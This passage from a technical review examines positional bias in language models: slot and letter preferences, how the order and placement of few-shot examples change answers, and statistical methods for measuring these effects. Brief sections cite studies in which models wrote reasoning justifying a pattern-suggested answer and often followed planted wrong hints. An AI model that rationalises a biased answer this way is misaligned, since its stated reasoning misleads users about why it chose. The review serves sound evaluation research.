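In *CARTE* (2026), a test of knowledge about France, examples instead reduced letter bias in two base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training in following instructions. Letter bias here means the share of a model's answers that would have to change for its letter counts to match those of the right answers. It fell from 34.5% to 4.8% in Claire-Mistral-7B and from 38.3% to 11.2% in Gemma-4-E2B, which mostly picked A without examples.

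For such a model, an example may be the first clear sign that it should answer with a letter, which would raise k. This would also explain why examples did not remove the bias of models that scored no better than chance, since a clearer task doesn't help a model that lacks the knowledge to do it. Either way, amplifying the bias can't be a general effect of examples.

### A pattern with no content to compete with it

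The most direct way to test whether examples teach a model to favour a slot is to choose a pattern and see whether the model follows it. In *ABCD*, Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026) made 1,000 meaningless questions from random words, each with four random-word options, and picked one option at random as the right answer. They tested thirteen open models with up to 32 billion parameters, giving each model five solved examples of the same kind. The right answer was in the same slot in all five examples and in the test question, and they repeated the test for each of the four slots.

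A model that only favours certain slots will average 25% over the four runs, as with Ovcharov's hidden questions. Amplifying this preference would not change the average, because a model that always answered A would score 100% in one run and 0% in the other three. All thirteen models averaged at least 40%, so they must have learned something from the pattern. GPT-OSS-20B and Nemotron-Cascade-8B averaged 95%.

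The results also show that models can learn to choose a slot they would not otherwise favour, which amplifying an existing preference can't explain. Without a pattern, every model chooses at least one slot no more than 25% of the time. With a pattern, the lowest accuracy of any model in any of the four runs was 30.1%, so every model chose at least one such slot more often.

The models followed the pattern in different ways. GPT-OSS-20B referred to the examples' answers in its written reasoning. Qwen3-8B averaged 67% without mentioning them. Gemma 3 27B followed the pattern much less consistently, averaging 44%.

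The models had probably learned, in large part, to repeat a letter. When Nowak and colleagues replaced the letters with identical dashes and asked for the full text of the chosen option, Gemma 3 27B's average fell to 27%, close to chance, and GPT-OSS-20B's fell to 54%. With no letters to copy, GPT-OSS-20B must still have been following the correct answer's position in the list.

The researchers used the same kind of pattern with real questions. The table compares accuracy with the options in their original order to average accuracy with the right answer always in the same slot, in both the examples and the test questions. CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge, and ARC tests school science.

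| Model | Random words, same slot | CommonsenseQA, original | CommonsenseQA, same slot | ARC, original | ARC, same slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95.4% | 74.3% | 84.4% | 87.9% | 93.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 89.1% | 63.9% | 88.9% | 90.3% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.1% | 84.2% | 86.7% | 97.4% | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 72.8% | 42.9% | 68.4% | 64.7% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.9% | 75.6% | 77.2% | 87.6% | 84.9% |
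| Gemma 3 27B | 44.4% | 80.7% | 82.9% | 96.6% | 96.6% |

The pattern helped most where a model had been getting many questions wrong. Qwen3-14B followed it on most of the nonsense questions but gained only 0.3 points on ARC, where it already answered nearly every question correctly. The pattern always pointed to the right answer in these tests, so following it could not improve a model's score on questions it already got right. The small gains therefore don't show that the model would ignore a pattern that pointed to a wrong answer.

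Models did not always use a helpful pattern. On MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with ten options per question, twelve of the thirteen models scored slightly or substantially lower when the right answer was always in one slot than when the options were in their original order. Phi-4 lost about 17 points. GPT-OSS-20B, which had followed the pattern almost perfectly on random words, lost about 3. Nowak and colleagues attribute the losses to reliance on the original positions, but that doesn't explain why the models didn't make up for them by following the pattern.

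### When the pattern points to a wrong answer

A pattern does more harm when it draws a model away from an answer it would otherwise have got right. An experiment by Turpin and colleagues (2023) suggested that this happens. According to *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues, 2024), examples whose right answer was always "(A)" led models to write reasoning that justified "(A)" on a new question. But when Chua and colleagues tried the same pattern on GPT-3.5, the effect was too weak to be useful in their tests, although misleading marks beside the options did sway the model.

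*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models on 100 questions from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions with five options each. Each prompt included three examples. In one condition, the position of the right answer varied across the examples. In the other two, the right answer in every example was B, and the right answer to the test question was also B in one condition and a different letter in the other.

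In the prompts in the paper's appendix, the test question includes all five options, including the correct one, and only the answer is left for the model to fill in. This contradicts the paper's description of the method, according to which the correct option is "omitted" from the test question, which would make a right answer impossible.

In a separate experiment without examples, the researchers added a sentence naming a wrong option as the correct answer. The last column of the table shows how often the models followed this hint.

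| Model | Accuracy, mixed examples | Accuracy, pattern right | Accuracy, pattern wrong | Chose B when it was wrong | Followed a wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86% | 86% | 90% | 2% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-5 | 93% | 92% | 94% | 2% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 80% | 97% | 1% | 85% |

The misleading pattern had almost no effect, although the same models usually followed an explicit hint. When the pattern pointed to B, a wrong answer, the three models made 19 errors in 300 answers. Five of those errors were B, about what chance would produce with four wrong options. Nineteen errors are too few to rule out a small pull towards B, but a strong one would be visible.

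Oddly, Gemini did worse when the pattern in the examples matched the right answer than when it didn't. It may choose B too rarely, whatever the examples look like, or it may have treated three Bs in a row as a reason to expect a different letter. Asking questions whose right answer is B after examples with mixed answers would help separate these explanations, but the experiment has no such condition.

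Afolabi and colleagues suggest that newer reasoning models may be more robust than those in earlier studies, or that MedQA may be too easy to expose the weakness. The models they tested also wrote a short explanation before answering, so the result may not hold when models answer directly.

*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) suggests that model size matters too. It tested two open models, OLMo3-7B and OLMo3-32B, on simple tasks in which the answers to the examples followed a pattern that the right answer to the test question broke. The examples either all had the same answer or had answers that formed a sequence such as 1, 2, 3. The 7B model strongly tended to continue the pattern. On a letter-counting task, its accuracy stayed near zero throughout pre-training, the first and longest stage of training. The 32B model did the task itself more often, but it could suddenly go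 back to following the pattern.

One possible mechanism is an induction head, a part of the attention step that finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next. In the radiator prompt, "Answer:" is followed by "B" twice, so an induction head would favour "B" the third time. The model could still give another letter if the rest of the network supports it strongly enough. The tasks in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* involve repeated answers in general, so they are evidence of copying rather than of a preference for a place in a list.

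### Whether following a pattern is a mistake

Following the examples can be sound inference. If the right answer in every example is B, that is evidence that the next one will be B, and a careful person with no other information would guess B too.

Bayes' rule gives the strength of this evidence. Suppose there is a 1% chance that whoever wrote the questions always puts the right answer in B, and that otherwise each of the four slots is equally likely. Three Bs in a row are certain if the rule holds and have a probability of (1/4)³ = 1/64 if it doesn't. The probability that the rule holds is then

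0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 1/64) = 0.39.

After five Bs, 1/64 becomes 1/1,024 and the probability rises to 91%.

If the rule holds with probability r and there are n options, the pattern multiplies the odds of B against any other option by 1 + n·r/(1 − r). The table gives this factor for several prompts where every example's answer is B.

| Examples | Options | Probability that the answer is always B | Factor in favour of B |
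|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 14% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 39% | 3.6 |
| 5 | 4 | 91% | 42 |
| 3 | 5 | 56% | 7.3 |

A sound reasoner would weigh this factor against the content. Suppose the content makes C 70% likely and each of the other three options 10% likely, so C is seven times as likely as B. Three examples favour B by a factor of only 3.6, so C is still the better answer, but five favour B by a factor of 42, which makes B better. If the content instead makes C 200 times as likely as B, even five examples shouldn't change the choice.

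In the two-option equations, p is on a logarithmic scale, so a factor of 3.6 shifts it by about 1.3 and a factor of 42 by about 3.7. A model that draws sound inferences from the examples therefore looks as if it has been taught to favour a slot, because p moves towards the slot in the pattern. This changes the answer only when the content is not decisive.

The options in the nonsense questions had no meaning, so the pattern in the examples was the only evidence available, and following it was not an error. GPT-OSS-20B's 95% therefore reflected better reasoning than Gemma 3 27B's 44%. The result still shows that models can learn to favour a slot from examples.

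The medical questions are different because the models could work out most of the answers. A sound reasoner would still have chosen by content whenever it was confident, even with a factor of 7.3, so sound inference predicts the low rate of wrong Bs on most questions. When a model was unsure, the same factor should have drawn it towards B. The 19 errors show no sign of that, so the models may have given the pattern less weight than the calculation implies.

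But the calculation depends heavily on the assumed 1%. If the starting probability of an always-B rule were 0.1%, three examples with five options would make B only 1.6 times as likely as each other option. A low starting probability is reasonable because few real exams put every right answer in the same slot, so a model that shifts only slightly towards B after three Bs is not making a mistake either.

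The objection doesn't apply to every effect of examples. Balanced examples give no reason to favour any slot, so a model that favours A more after seeing them is making an error. So is a model that gives up an answer the content clearly supports. The best candidate for this second error is OLMo3-7B's copying on tasks it could have solved. But a model that can't count letters can do little better than repeat the usual answer, so its failure on that task may be due to a lack of skill rather than a misuse of the pattern.

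Even a model that infers soundly from its examples can favour a slot when the user did not intend it to. Someone who writes two examples to show the answer format may put both right answers in B by accident, as in the radiator prompt. By the calculation above, those two Bs favour "electrical" by a factor of 1.6, which should not change the answer of any model that knows what a radiator does. But if the model is unsure, the two Bs could decide the answer, and the user could not tell this from the letter alone.

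## Whether the order and placement of examples change decisions

Reordering the solved examples in a prompt, or moving the whole block (for instance, from before the question to after it), can affect a model's decision even when the examples' answers stay the same. Neither change alters the question's options or their order, so a model that always chose the first option would give the same answer every time. If the answer changes, and not by chance, the model is responding to another part of the layout.

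### Copying the last answer

In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 classify film reviews as positive or negative after four solved examples. Changing only the order of the examples could move the accuracy of the 2.7-billion-parameter version from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. The model tended to repeat the most common answer among the examples and the answer nearest the end. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, nearly 90% of its predictions were negative, although half of the test reviews were positive.

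Repeating the most common answer can be sound inference, as with the answer-position patterns in the previous section. If someone starts by treating every possible share of positive reviews as equally likely, then after three positive examples and one negative, the chance that the next review is positive is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or two thirds. The order of the examples doesn't affect this result, but GPT-3 strongly favored negative.

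Zhao and colleagues found that these biases usually shift the model's probabilities in one direction while leaving it able to tell positive and negative reviews apart. With one prompt, the model would have been 94% accurate if the threshold for calling a review positive had been a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.5. In the two-option equations, this bias corresponds to a p of about 0.75 towards "positive".

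Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, compared all 24 orders of four examples in GPT-2 and GPT-3 models. On film reviews, accuracy varied less in the larger GPT-3 model, with a standard deviation of 10.7 points for the 2.7-billion-parameter version and 0.6 for the 175-billion-parameter one. But the larger model still had a standard deviation of 7.3 points when telling subjective sentences from objective ones. Adding more examples didn't reliably reduce the variation either.

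Good orders for one model were often poor for another. One order scored 88.7% with a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and 51.6% with a 0.8-billion one. Copying the last answer would not explain this by itself, because it should make the same orders bad for every model. The models may share this habit but differ in which label they favour to begin with. An order ending with a negative review would then correct a model that leans towards "positive" and harm one that leans towards "negative". This would fit another of Lu and colleagues' findings, that most failing orders led the model to give one label far too often.

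### List order mistaken for word frequency

Zhao and colleagues described a third bias, towards words that are common in the training text. When GPT-3 sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 categories of equal size, it chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". In *Cognitive Biases, Task Complexity, and Result Intepretability in Large Language Models*, Mina, Ruiz-Fernández and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on other models with eight of the categories. The models favoured "Company", which the prompt listed first, and "Book", which it listed last.

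When Mina and colleagues shuffled the list for every entry, the preference for "Company" disappeared, so the word's position had caused it. The preference for "Book" remained, but frequency doesn't readily explain it, because "Book" wasn't the most common of the eight words. Part of the apparent bias towards common words was therefore due to primacy and recency.

The same study shows that one model can favour both the first option in a list and the last example in a prompt. On science questions without examples, the base version of FLOR 1.3B strongly favoured the first option and showed no recency bias. On film reviews with four mostly negative examples, its predictions tended to follow the label of the last example, with a correlation-like score of 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. The base version of Mistral 7B scored 0.03. Not every model copies the last example's answer, and this effect is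 separate from a preference for an option's position.

### Example order in newer models

Order still matters in newer models, though it usually affects accuracy much less than in GPT-3. *Order Matters* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters, plus GPT-5 nano. The study put each of ten sets of examples in ten random orders and measured accuracy on 500 test questions. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 points across orders of the same examples and 2.3 points across different sets. With a standard deviation of 2.0 points, the best of ten orders would typically score about six points higher than the worst.

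The spread for GPT-5 nano, 2.3 points, was larger than for most of the open models. Some of it may be random variation.

Order mattered more for sorting texts by topic than for school arithmetic. The standard deviation was 2.7 points on two of the topic datasets and 1.4 on arithmetic. One possible reason is that topic labels recur, so the model can copy the last example's answer, whereas each arithmetic problem has its own answer. *Order Matters* also found that the best order for one set of mathematics problems was no better than average on another.

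Order seems to matter less when the examples are balanced. In *Leveraging positional bias of LLM in-context learning*, Szczęsny, Markiewicz and colleagues gave two Llama 3 models and Mixtral the same number of examples from every class and compared five ways of ordering them, using a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Averaged over four datasets, the best and worst orders differed by 2.7 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, 1.5 for Mixtral and 1.0 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The gap could be larger on a single dataset. In sarcasm detection, the smaller Llama's score ranged from 70.6 to 77.8.

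### Why the first and last examples may stand out

In *Rapid Selection and Ordering of In-Context Demonstrations via Prompt Embedding Clustering*, Pham, Le and colleagues (2025) looked for a cause of order effects inside the network. They put five examples in all 120 possible orders and compared the vectors at the last token, from which the model predicts its answer. Prompts with the same first example had similar vectors, as did prompts with the same last example, though to a lesser degree. In small networks trained for the study, the causal mask contributed to the influence of early tokens, while the mask and the position encoding together gave late tokens their influence.

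A strong influence from the first example is compatible with GPT-3's tendency to copy the last answer. Similar vectors show that an example affects the model's internal state, but they don't show which answer the model then favours.

Pham and colleagues also prove that, in an idealised network with a causal mask, two prompts that begin with the same token end up in the same state if the network is deep enough. This theorem is of limited use in explaining the effect of examples, because both orders of the two examples in the radiator prompt begin with the word "Question", and the theorem would therefore predict that their order stops mattering.

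### Moving the whole block

Cobbina and Zhou kept five examples in the same order and moved them as a block between four places in the prompt, three before the question and one after it, at the end of the user's message. They tested ten open models from the Qwen, Llama 3, Mistral and Cohere families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on eight tasks ranging from exam questions to summaries.

The study used two measures. Accuracy change is the accuracy with examples in a given place minus the accuracy without examples. Prediction change is a flip rate, the share of answers that change when the examples move from their usual place at the start of the user's message to another place.

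Cobbina and Zhou report that placing the examples early in the prompt improved accuracy by up to 6 points. Placing them at the end changed more than 30% of predictions on question-answering tasks without improving accuracy. The harm from late placement has stronger support than the benefit from early placement. On the MMLU exam, average accuracy was 69% to 70% for all three placements before the question, with no significant differences among them, and 45% when the examples came after the question.

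The table compares the usual place with the end of the message for each model, on MMLU and on the ARC science questions.

| Model | MMLU, examples before | MMLU, examples after | ARC, examples before | ARC, examples after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 50% | 38% | 69% | 63% |
| Qwen 7B | 69% | 41% | 89% | 84% |
| Qwen 72B | 81% | 82% | 95% | 95% |
| Cohere 8B | 93% | 5% | 78% | 73% |
| Cohere 32B | 96% | 86% | 83% | 86% |
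| Mistral 7B | 46% | 29% | 64% | 57% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 56% | 12% | 74% | 46% |
| Llama 3 3B | 57% | 23% | 74% | 69% |
| Llama 3 8B | 58% | 57% | 79% | 75% |
| Llama 3 70B | 81% | 77% | 92% | 92% |

The two largest models barely changed on either test. They varied more on other tests, and Llama 3 70B's score on arithmetic problems rose from 12 to 42 when the examples came last. Cobbina and Zhou conclude that no placement is best for every model and task.

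A preference for one option position can't explain Cohere 8B's drop from 93% to 5% on MMLU, because the model would still be right about a quarter of the time. A 5% score requires some other failure, such as answering the wrong question or replying in a format that the scoring program can't parse. The 93% is also odd, since it is well above the score of the much larger Qwen 72B.

The ten models averaged only 34% on MMLU without examples, half their score with five. Five solved questions can't teach a model enough about 57 subjects to explain that gap, so the examples probably helped mainly by showing the models how to reply. They seem to have done this less well when placed after the question.

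### Three ways to rearrange a prompt

The most recent evidence comes from Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*. They asked ten frontier models to rate 200 sentences from film reviews on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. Each prompt had 25 solved examples, five for each rating. They rearranged the prompt in three ways:

- **Label order.** In one version, 1 means very negative and 5 very positive. In the other, the numbers run the opposite way, both in the instructions and in the examples. A model that answers 5 both times has reversed its verdict.
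- **Example order.** The same 25 examples appear in four orders: a base order, from most negative to most positive, the reverse, and a random order.
- **Placement.** The examples come before the test sentence, after it, or half before and half after.

The first three columns of numbers in the table are flip rates at temperature 0. The last two are from a separate run at temperature 0.7, in which the models also received one prompt twice, unchanged.

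| Model | Label order | Example order | Placement | Same prompt twice, temp. 0.7 | Label order, temp. 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0% | 24.0% | 22.5% | 5.0% | 16.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.5% | 18.0% | 61.5% | 0.0% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.5% | 18.0% | 32.5% | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 19.5% | 24.5% | 20.0% | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.0% | 10.0% | 13.5% | 4.5% | 13.0% |
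| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% | 13.0% | 14.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 18.0% | 30.5% | 34.0% | 16.0% | 21.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 19.5% | 33.0% | 39.4% | 6.0% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 17.0% | 12.0% | 17.5% | 13.5% | 15.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 9.5% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 7.5% | 9.5% |

All 30 combinations of model and rearrangement produced flips, with rates from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 on label order to 61.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on placement. Sonnet's accuracy fell by 26 points when the examples came after the test sentence. The columns are not directly comparable, because a decision counts as flipped if it changes in any arrangement, and example order has four arrangements while label order has two.

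Wang and colleagues call all 30 results significant because no confidence interval includes zero. With the type of interval they use, a single flip among the 200 sentences is enough to exclude zero, so the test doesn't rule out chance. They treat temperature 0 as free of random variation, but commercial models don't always give the same output for the same prompt at that setting.

The comparison with a repeated prompt is more informative. When the labels were reordered, six models changed their decisions significantly more often than when the same prompt was repeated. The two DeepSeek models, Qwen3.7-Plus and Grok 4.3 did not. Wang and colleagues argue that random variation hides the effect in these four models. That is possible, but the data can't show it.

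They had no such comparison for example order or placement, but the same figures give a rough limit on how many flips chance could cause. If a model changes 5% of its answers when a prompt is repeated, three further arrangements should flip at most 15% of items by chance. The flip rate for example order exceeds this limit in six models. Placement has only two further arrangements, so its limit is lower, and the flip rate exceeds it in nine models, all except Qwen3.7-Plus. Some of the margins are small, and the limit assumes that answers vary no more at temperature 0 than at 0.7. Even so, chance can't plausibly explain Sonnet's 61.5% or Llama 4 Maverick's 39.4%.

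These results come from models that had little or no chance to reason. Wang and colleagues disabled reasoning and asked for a single digit, but five of the models still produced between 126 and 512 hidden tokens per answer. The four models that didn't clearly exceed chance on label order produced the most hidden tokens.

### The number of examples

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of examples in tests of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, on five sets of reviews and social media posts. The table gives the model's average accuracy and flip rates, calculated from the reported baseline and changes. Each flip rate here compares only two arrangements.

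| Examples per class | Accuracy | Labels reversed | Random or ascending order | Random or descending order | Examples before or after | Examples before or split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.7% | 19.6% | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | 60.0% | 16.1% | 14.0% | 18.8% | 47.8% | 28.4% |
| 3 | 56.4% | 12.6% | 22.1% | 19.9% | 39.4% | 36.5% |
| 5 | 55.6% | 12.7% | 30.8% | 26.1% | 54.0% | 48.6% |

Removing all the examples raised label-order flips by 6.9 points, probably because the examples had made the meaning of the numbers clearer. If they had strengthened any positional habit the model already had, removing them should have lowered these flips. The examples did not improve accuracy, which was highest without them.

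With fewer examples, the model mostly changed its decisions less often when the examples moved. This is partly because sorting 25 examples by rating puts five with the same rating at the end of the prompt, whereas sorting five puts only one there. The results also varied widely. For ascending order, the drop from five examples per class to one was 16.8 points, with a standard deviation of 14.2. Overall, adding examples reduced one kind of instability in this model but introduced two others that can't occur without examples.

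### What the label-order test measures

If a model's verdict flips when a rating scale is reversed, the cause may not be a preference for a position or a number. People usually give high numbers to things they like, and models have seen many such ratings. A model may therefore give an excellent film a 5 even when the prompt defines 5 as very negative. This mistake depends on both the model's judgment of the film and the usual meaning of high numbers.

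Another experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this explanation. When they removed the description of the labels and left only the instruction "Classify the sentiment:", Qwen3-8B's label-order flips rose by 48.8 points, to about 62%. The examples still showed which number went with which sentiment, but apparently could not override the usual meaning of the scale.

The flip rate rose even more, by 59.5 points, when the labels were words such as "negative" instead of numbers. This result is hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues write that they also reverse the labels on the examples. If they did this with word labels, a glowing review would be labeled "very negative", and a model that ignored the false labels and judged the test sentence correctly would count as flipping.

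When Wang and colleagues merged the five ratings into two and dropped the neutral sentences, accuracy rose by 43.9 points and every flip rate fell, by between 17 and 49 points. This fits the view that layout matters most in close calls, because the model no longer had to separate "negative" from "very negative". Some of the drop in flip rates is automatic, though, because changes between those two ratings no longer count as flips.

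### Whether the model still sees the same task

Moving the examples after the question changes more than their position. Here is a made-up prompt in the layout that lowered Sonnet's accuracy, shortened to two examples:

```
Rate the sentence on a scale from 1 (very negative)
to 5 (very positive). Answer with the number only.

Sentence: The second half drags a little.
Label:

Sentence: A dull and endless film.
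Label: 1

Sentence: One of the best films of the year.
Label: 5
```

The empty label belongs to the first sentence, but the text ends with a solved example. A model has to apply the instruction to the unlabeled sentence near the top. If it rates the last sentence instead, it will answer 5. It would also answer 5 if it understood the task but copied the most recent label, so a single reply doesn't show whether the model misread the task or used a positional shortcut.

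A third possible explanation is the causal mask, which lets each token draw only on earlier ones. Tokens in the test sentence can therefore use the examples only if the examples come first. If the examples come last, only later tokens can combine them with the test sentence, so they may help less even if the model neither misreads the task nor copies an answer.

Reasoning should reduce misreadings, because it gives the model a chance to work out which sentence it has to label. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the thinking version of Qwen3-8B had 21.0 points fewer flips than the ordinary version when the examples moved after the sentence, and 18.3 points fewer when they were split around it, but its label-order flips rose by 9.4 points. Thinking therefore helped where the layout had made the task harder to read, but didn't make the model steadier in general. Reasoning could also have helped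 by weakening a habit of copying the last label. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to change the label of the final example, or mark the test sentence so clearly that the model could not mistake it for another.

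## How to test a model for position-based shortcuts

A test for positional shortcuts changes one part of a prompt's layout at a time and keeps the content fixed. The first steps check whether order changes a model's answers more than chance does. Later steps separate the effect of an option's position from the effect of its label, compare the influence of position with that of content, and measure the effect of few-shot examples. Anyone who can send a few hundred questions to a model can run these steps.

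### Reorder the options, then repeat the prompt

A test can start by showing each item with its options in every possible order. This takes two prompts per item for two options, six for three, 24 for four and 120 for five. For longer lists, the tester can instead rotate the options, repeatedly moving the last one to the front until the list is back in its original order. A list of K options then needs only K prompts, and each option appears in each position once. Rotations keep most neighbours together, so they can miss an effect that depends on which option comes just before another. Adding a few random orders reduces that risk.

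Two orders per item are not enough for long lists. *Maya a1* found that, among questions whose answers changed somewhere in a larger set of orders, two random orders would have revealed the change for 77% of those with three options, 56% with five and 48% with twelve. Even the larger set missed some, since the flip rate on the twelve-option questions rose from 26.7% with six orders to 35.2% with 24.

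If the questions have known answers, a test can also move only the correct answer. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) swapped the correct answer with the option in the target slot and left the other two in place. This method measures accuracy for each slot but, as the paper notes, can't distinguish a preference for a slot from a preference for its letter.

The next step is to send each prompt again unchanged, because answers may vary even at temperature 0. Ovcharov twice gave two Claude models the options for 8,128 legal questions at that setting. Haiku 4.5 gave the same answers both times, while Sonnet 4.6 changed 132 of them, or 1.6%. Compared with the answers they had given three months earlier through another company's service, both models' answers differed on about one item in 15. It is therefore best to send all the prompts through one service within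 a short period.

The number of repeats should match the number of orders, so flips over four orders need comparing with flips over four repeats.

These steps test whether larger models and longer reasoning remove the effect. If they do, a model that is large enough or has its thinking mode on should change its answer no more often when the options or examples are reordered than when the same prompt is repeated.

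### Measures and statistical tests

Four measures describe the results:

- Flip rate = items whose answer changes in at least one arrangement / all items
- Accuracy spread = max a_j − min a_j, where a_j is the accuracy with the right answer in slot j
- First-choice rate = choices of the first slot / all valid choices
- Total-variation distance from uniform = ½ Σ |q_j − 1/K|, where q_j is the share of choices in slot j and K is the number of slots

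The total-variation distance is the share of choices that would have to move to another slot for the model to choose every slot equally often. *When the Judge Acts* (2026) tested a Qwen model that picks the best of several images. With four images, each shown once in every slot, the model chose the four slots 52.5%, 20.4%, 14.4% and 12.8% of the time. The distance is about 0.275, so more than a quarter of its choices would have to move.

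The first-choice rate and the total-variation distance need a balanced set of orders, in which every option appears in every slot equally often. A model that ignores order then chooses each of the K slots 1/K of the time, whether its answers are right or wrong. Without that balance, the two measures reflect both the model's preference for certain positions and where the right answers were placed. *PerSo* warns of this problem for its human annotators, who mostly saw the right answer in second place.

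A flip rate from a few hundred items is an estimate. A Wilson interval gives the range of true rates under which the observed count would not be surprising, and it gives sensible results even when the count is close to zero. In the film-review experiment by Wang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed none of its 200 answers on a repeat. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to 1.9%, while the simplest textbook formula would give an interval of zero width, as if the model could never change an answer.

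McNemar's test compares two conditions on the same items, such as accuracy with the right answer first and accuracy with it last. It ignores items with the same result in both conditions, because they carry no information about the difference. It counts the items that were right only in the first condition (a) and only in the second (b). If the conditions don't differ, each of these items is equally likely to be in either group, like a coin toss. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) uses the statistic (a − b)²/(a + b), which in that case exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. When a + b is small, it is safer to use a sign test, which calculates the coin-toss probability exactly.

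*Maya a1* gives a formula for choosing the number of items. At the usual 5% significance threshold, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.8 × √(d/n), where n is the number of items and d is the share whose result differs between the two conditions. If d is 20%, 200 items can detect a difference of about 9 percentage points, and detecting a difference of 5 points takes about 630 items.

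### A worked example

Suppose a model compares 100 pairs, each in both orders. It picks the same option both times in 70 pairs, the first slot both times in 24, and the second slot both times in 6.

The flip rate is 30%, with a Wilson interval from 22% to 40%. The first-choice rate is 59% (118 of 200 choices), which makes the bias look much milder. Each of the 70 consistent pairs adds one first-slot choice, and each of the 24 pairs in which the model chose the first slot both times adds two.

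Comparing the 24 with the 6 shows whether the model favours one slot. If it favoured neither, the 30 flipped pairs should split about evenly, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.0014 (two-sided sign test). The model therefore almost certainly leans towards the first slot.

Now suppose 5% of answers change when the same prompt is repeated. Chance would produce about 5 flips in 100 pairs, and order would account for roughly 25 of the 30. This subtraction slightly understates the effect of order, because random variation can also cancel a flip. If t is the share of pairs that order alone would flip, and random variation is equally likely on every pair, then 0.95t + 0.05(1 − t) = 0.30, which gives t ≈ 0.28.

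The sign test stays the same because random flips should favour the two slots equally. They could explain two or three of the 6, but not a 24 to 6 split. Even if 25% of answers changed on a repeat, the uneven split would still be evidence of a lean towards the first slot, though we could learn little about order from the flip rate.

McNemar's test can check whether swapping causes more changes than repeating. Suppose 30 pairs changed on the swap, 5 changed on the repeat, and 3 changed on both. Then 27 pairs changed only on the swap and 2 only on the repeat. If swapping made no difference, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.000002.

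Pairs with the same winner in both orders only dilute the evidence in a sign test for position bias. pairwiseLLM's *Prompt Template Positional Bias Testing*, a guide to software for comparing texts, describes a similar test on 20 short pieces of writing, which make 190 pairs. Its p-values use all 380 choices from judging each pair in both orders, as if those choices were independent. The table compares the guide's p-values for one of its prompts with sign tests on only the pairs whose winner changed with the order. The counts are calculated from the proportions in the guide.

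| Model | Pairs flipped | First slot both times | Second slot both times | p, all choices | p, flipped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 11 | 9 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 | 2 | 10 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 22 | 0 | 22 | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| GPT-4o | 31 | 0 | 31 | 0.002 | below 0.001 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 31 | 30 | 1 | 0.003 | below 0.001 |

All 22 of Opus 4.5's flips went to the second slot, a one-sided pattern that is hard to see from its first-choice rate of 44%. The guide's method finds no bias in GPT-4.1, but the flipped pairs give moderate evidence of bias. Sonnet 4.5 chose the first slot 50.5% of the time, yet about one pair in ten flipped. Its flips split almost evenly between the slots, so they could be random variation or a bias toward the first slot on some pairs and the second on others. Only repeating the same prompt could distinguish these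 explanations.

### Separate the slot from the label

Testers can separate the effect of slot from that of label by assigning labels to slots at random, independently of the order of the options. They can then count the model's choices by slot and by label. A preference for the label "A" shows up in the label count but averages out of the slot count. Only a preference for a slot supports the view that models decide by position.

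*When the Judge Acts* replaced the letter labels with two-character codes to rule out a preference for the first symbol of a series, and its Qwen model still favoured the first slot. The study also checked the reply format, because its main prompt asked for a full ranking, which could have drawn the model towards the first label. When asked only to name its choice, the model still took the first image 44.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% if its choices had been spread evenly.

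### Remove the difference, then restore it

Giving a model a list of identical options, as in the *Maya a1* test, directly measures how much position affects its choice, as long as the labels are random. The total-variation distance between the model's probabilities of choosing each position and a uniform distribution summarises this effect.

The model's probabilities are better to use than its answers, where they are available, because under greedy decoding a model that gives the first slot a 51% probability picks it every time, just like one that gives it 99%. With two identical options, the p of the two-option equations is the natural logarithm of P(first)/P(second), so a 73% chance of choosing the first gives a p of about 1. If the probabilities are not available, sampling many answers at temperature 1 gives an estimate of them.

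An uneven split between identical options does not show how often position decides in practice, because it could occur whether models generally decide by position or use it only to settle close calls. The split is more useful for testing whether model size or reasoning removes the shortcut, since a model that rarely flips can still have a large p. Identical options are also an unusual task. A model may take the duplicates for a mistake and refuse to choose, and its preference for a position may be different when the options differ.

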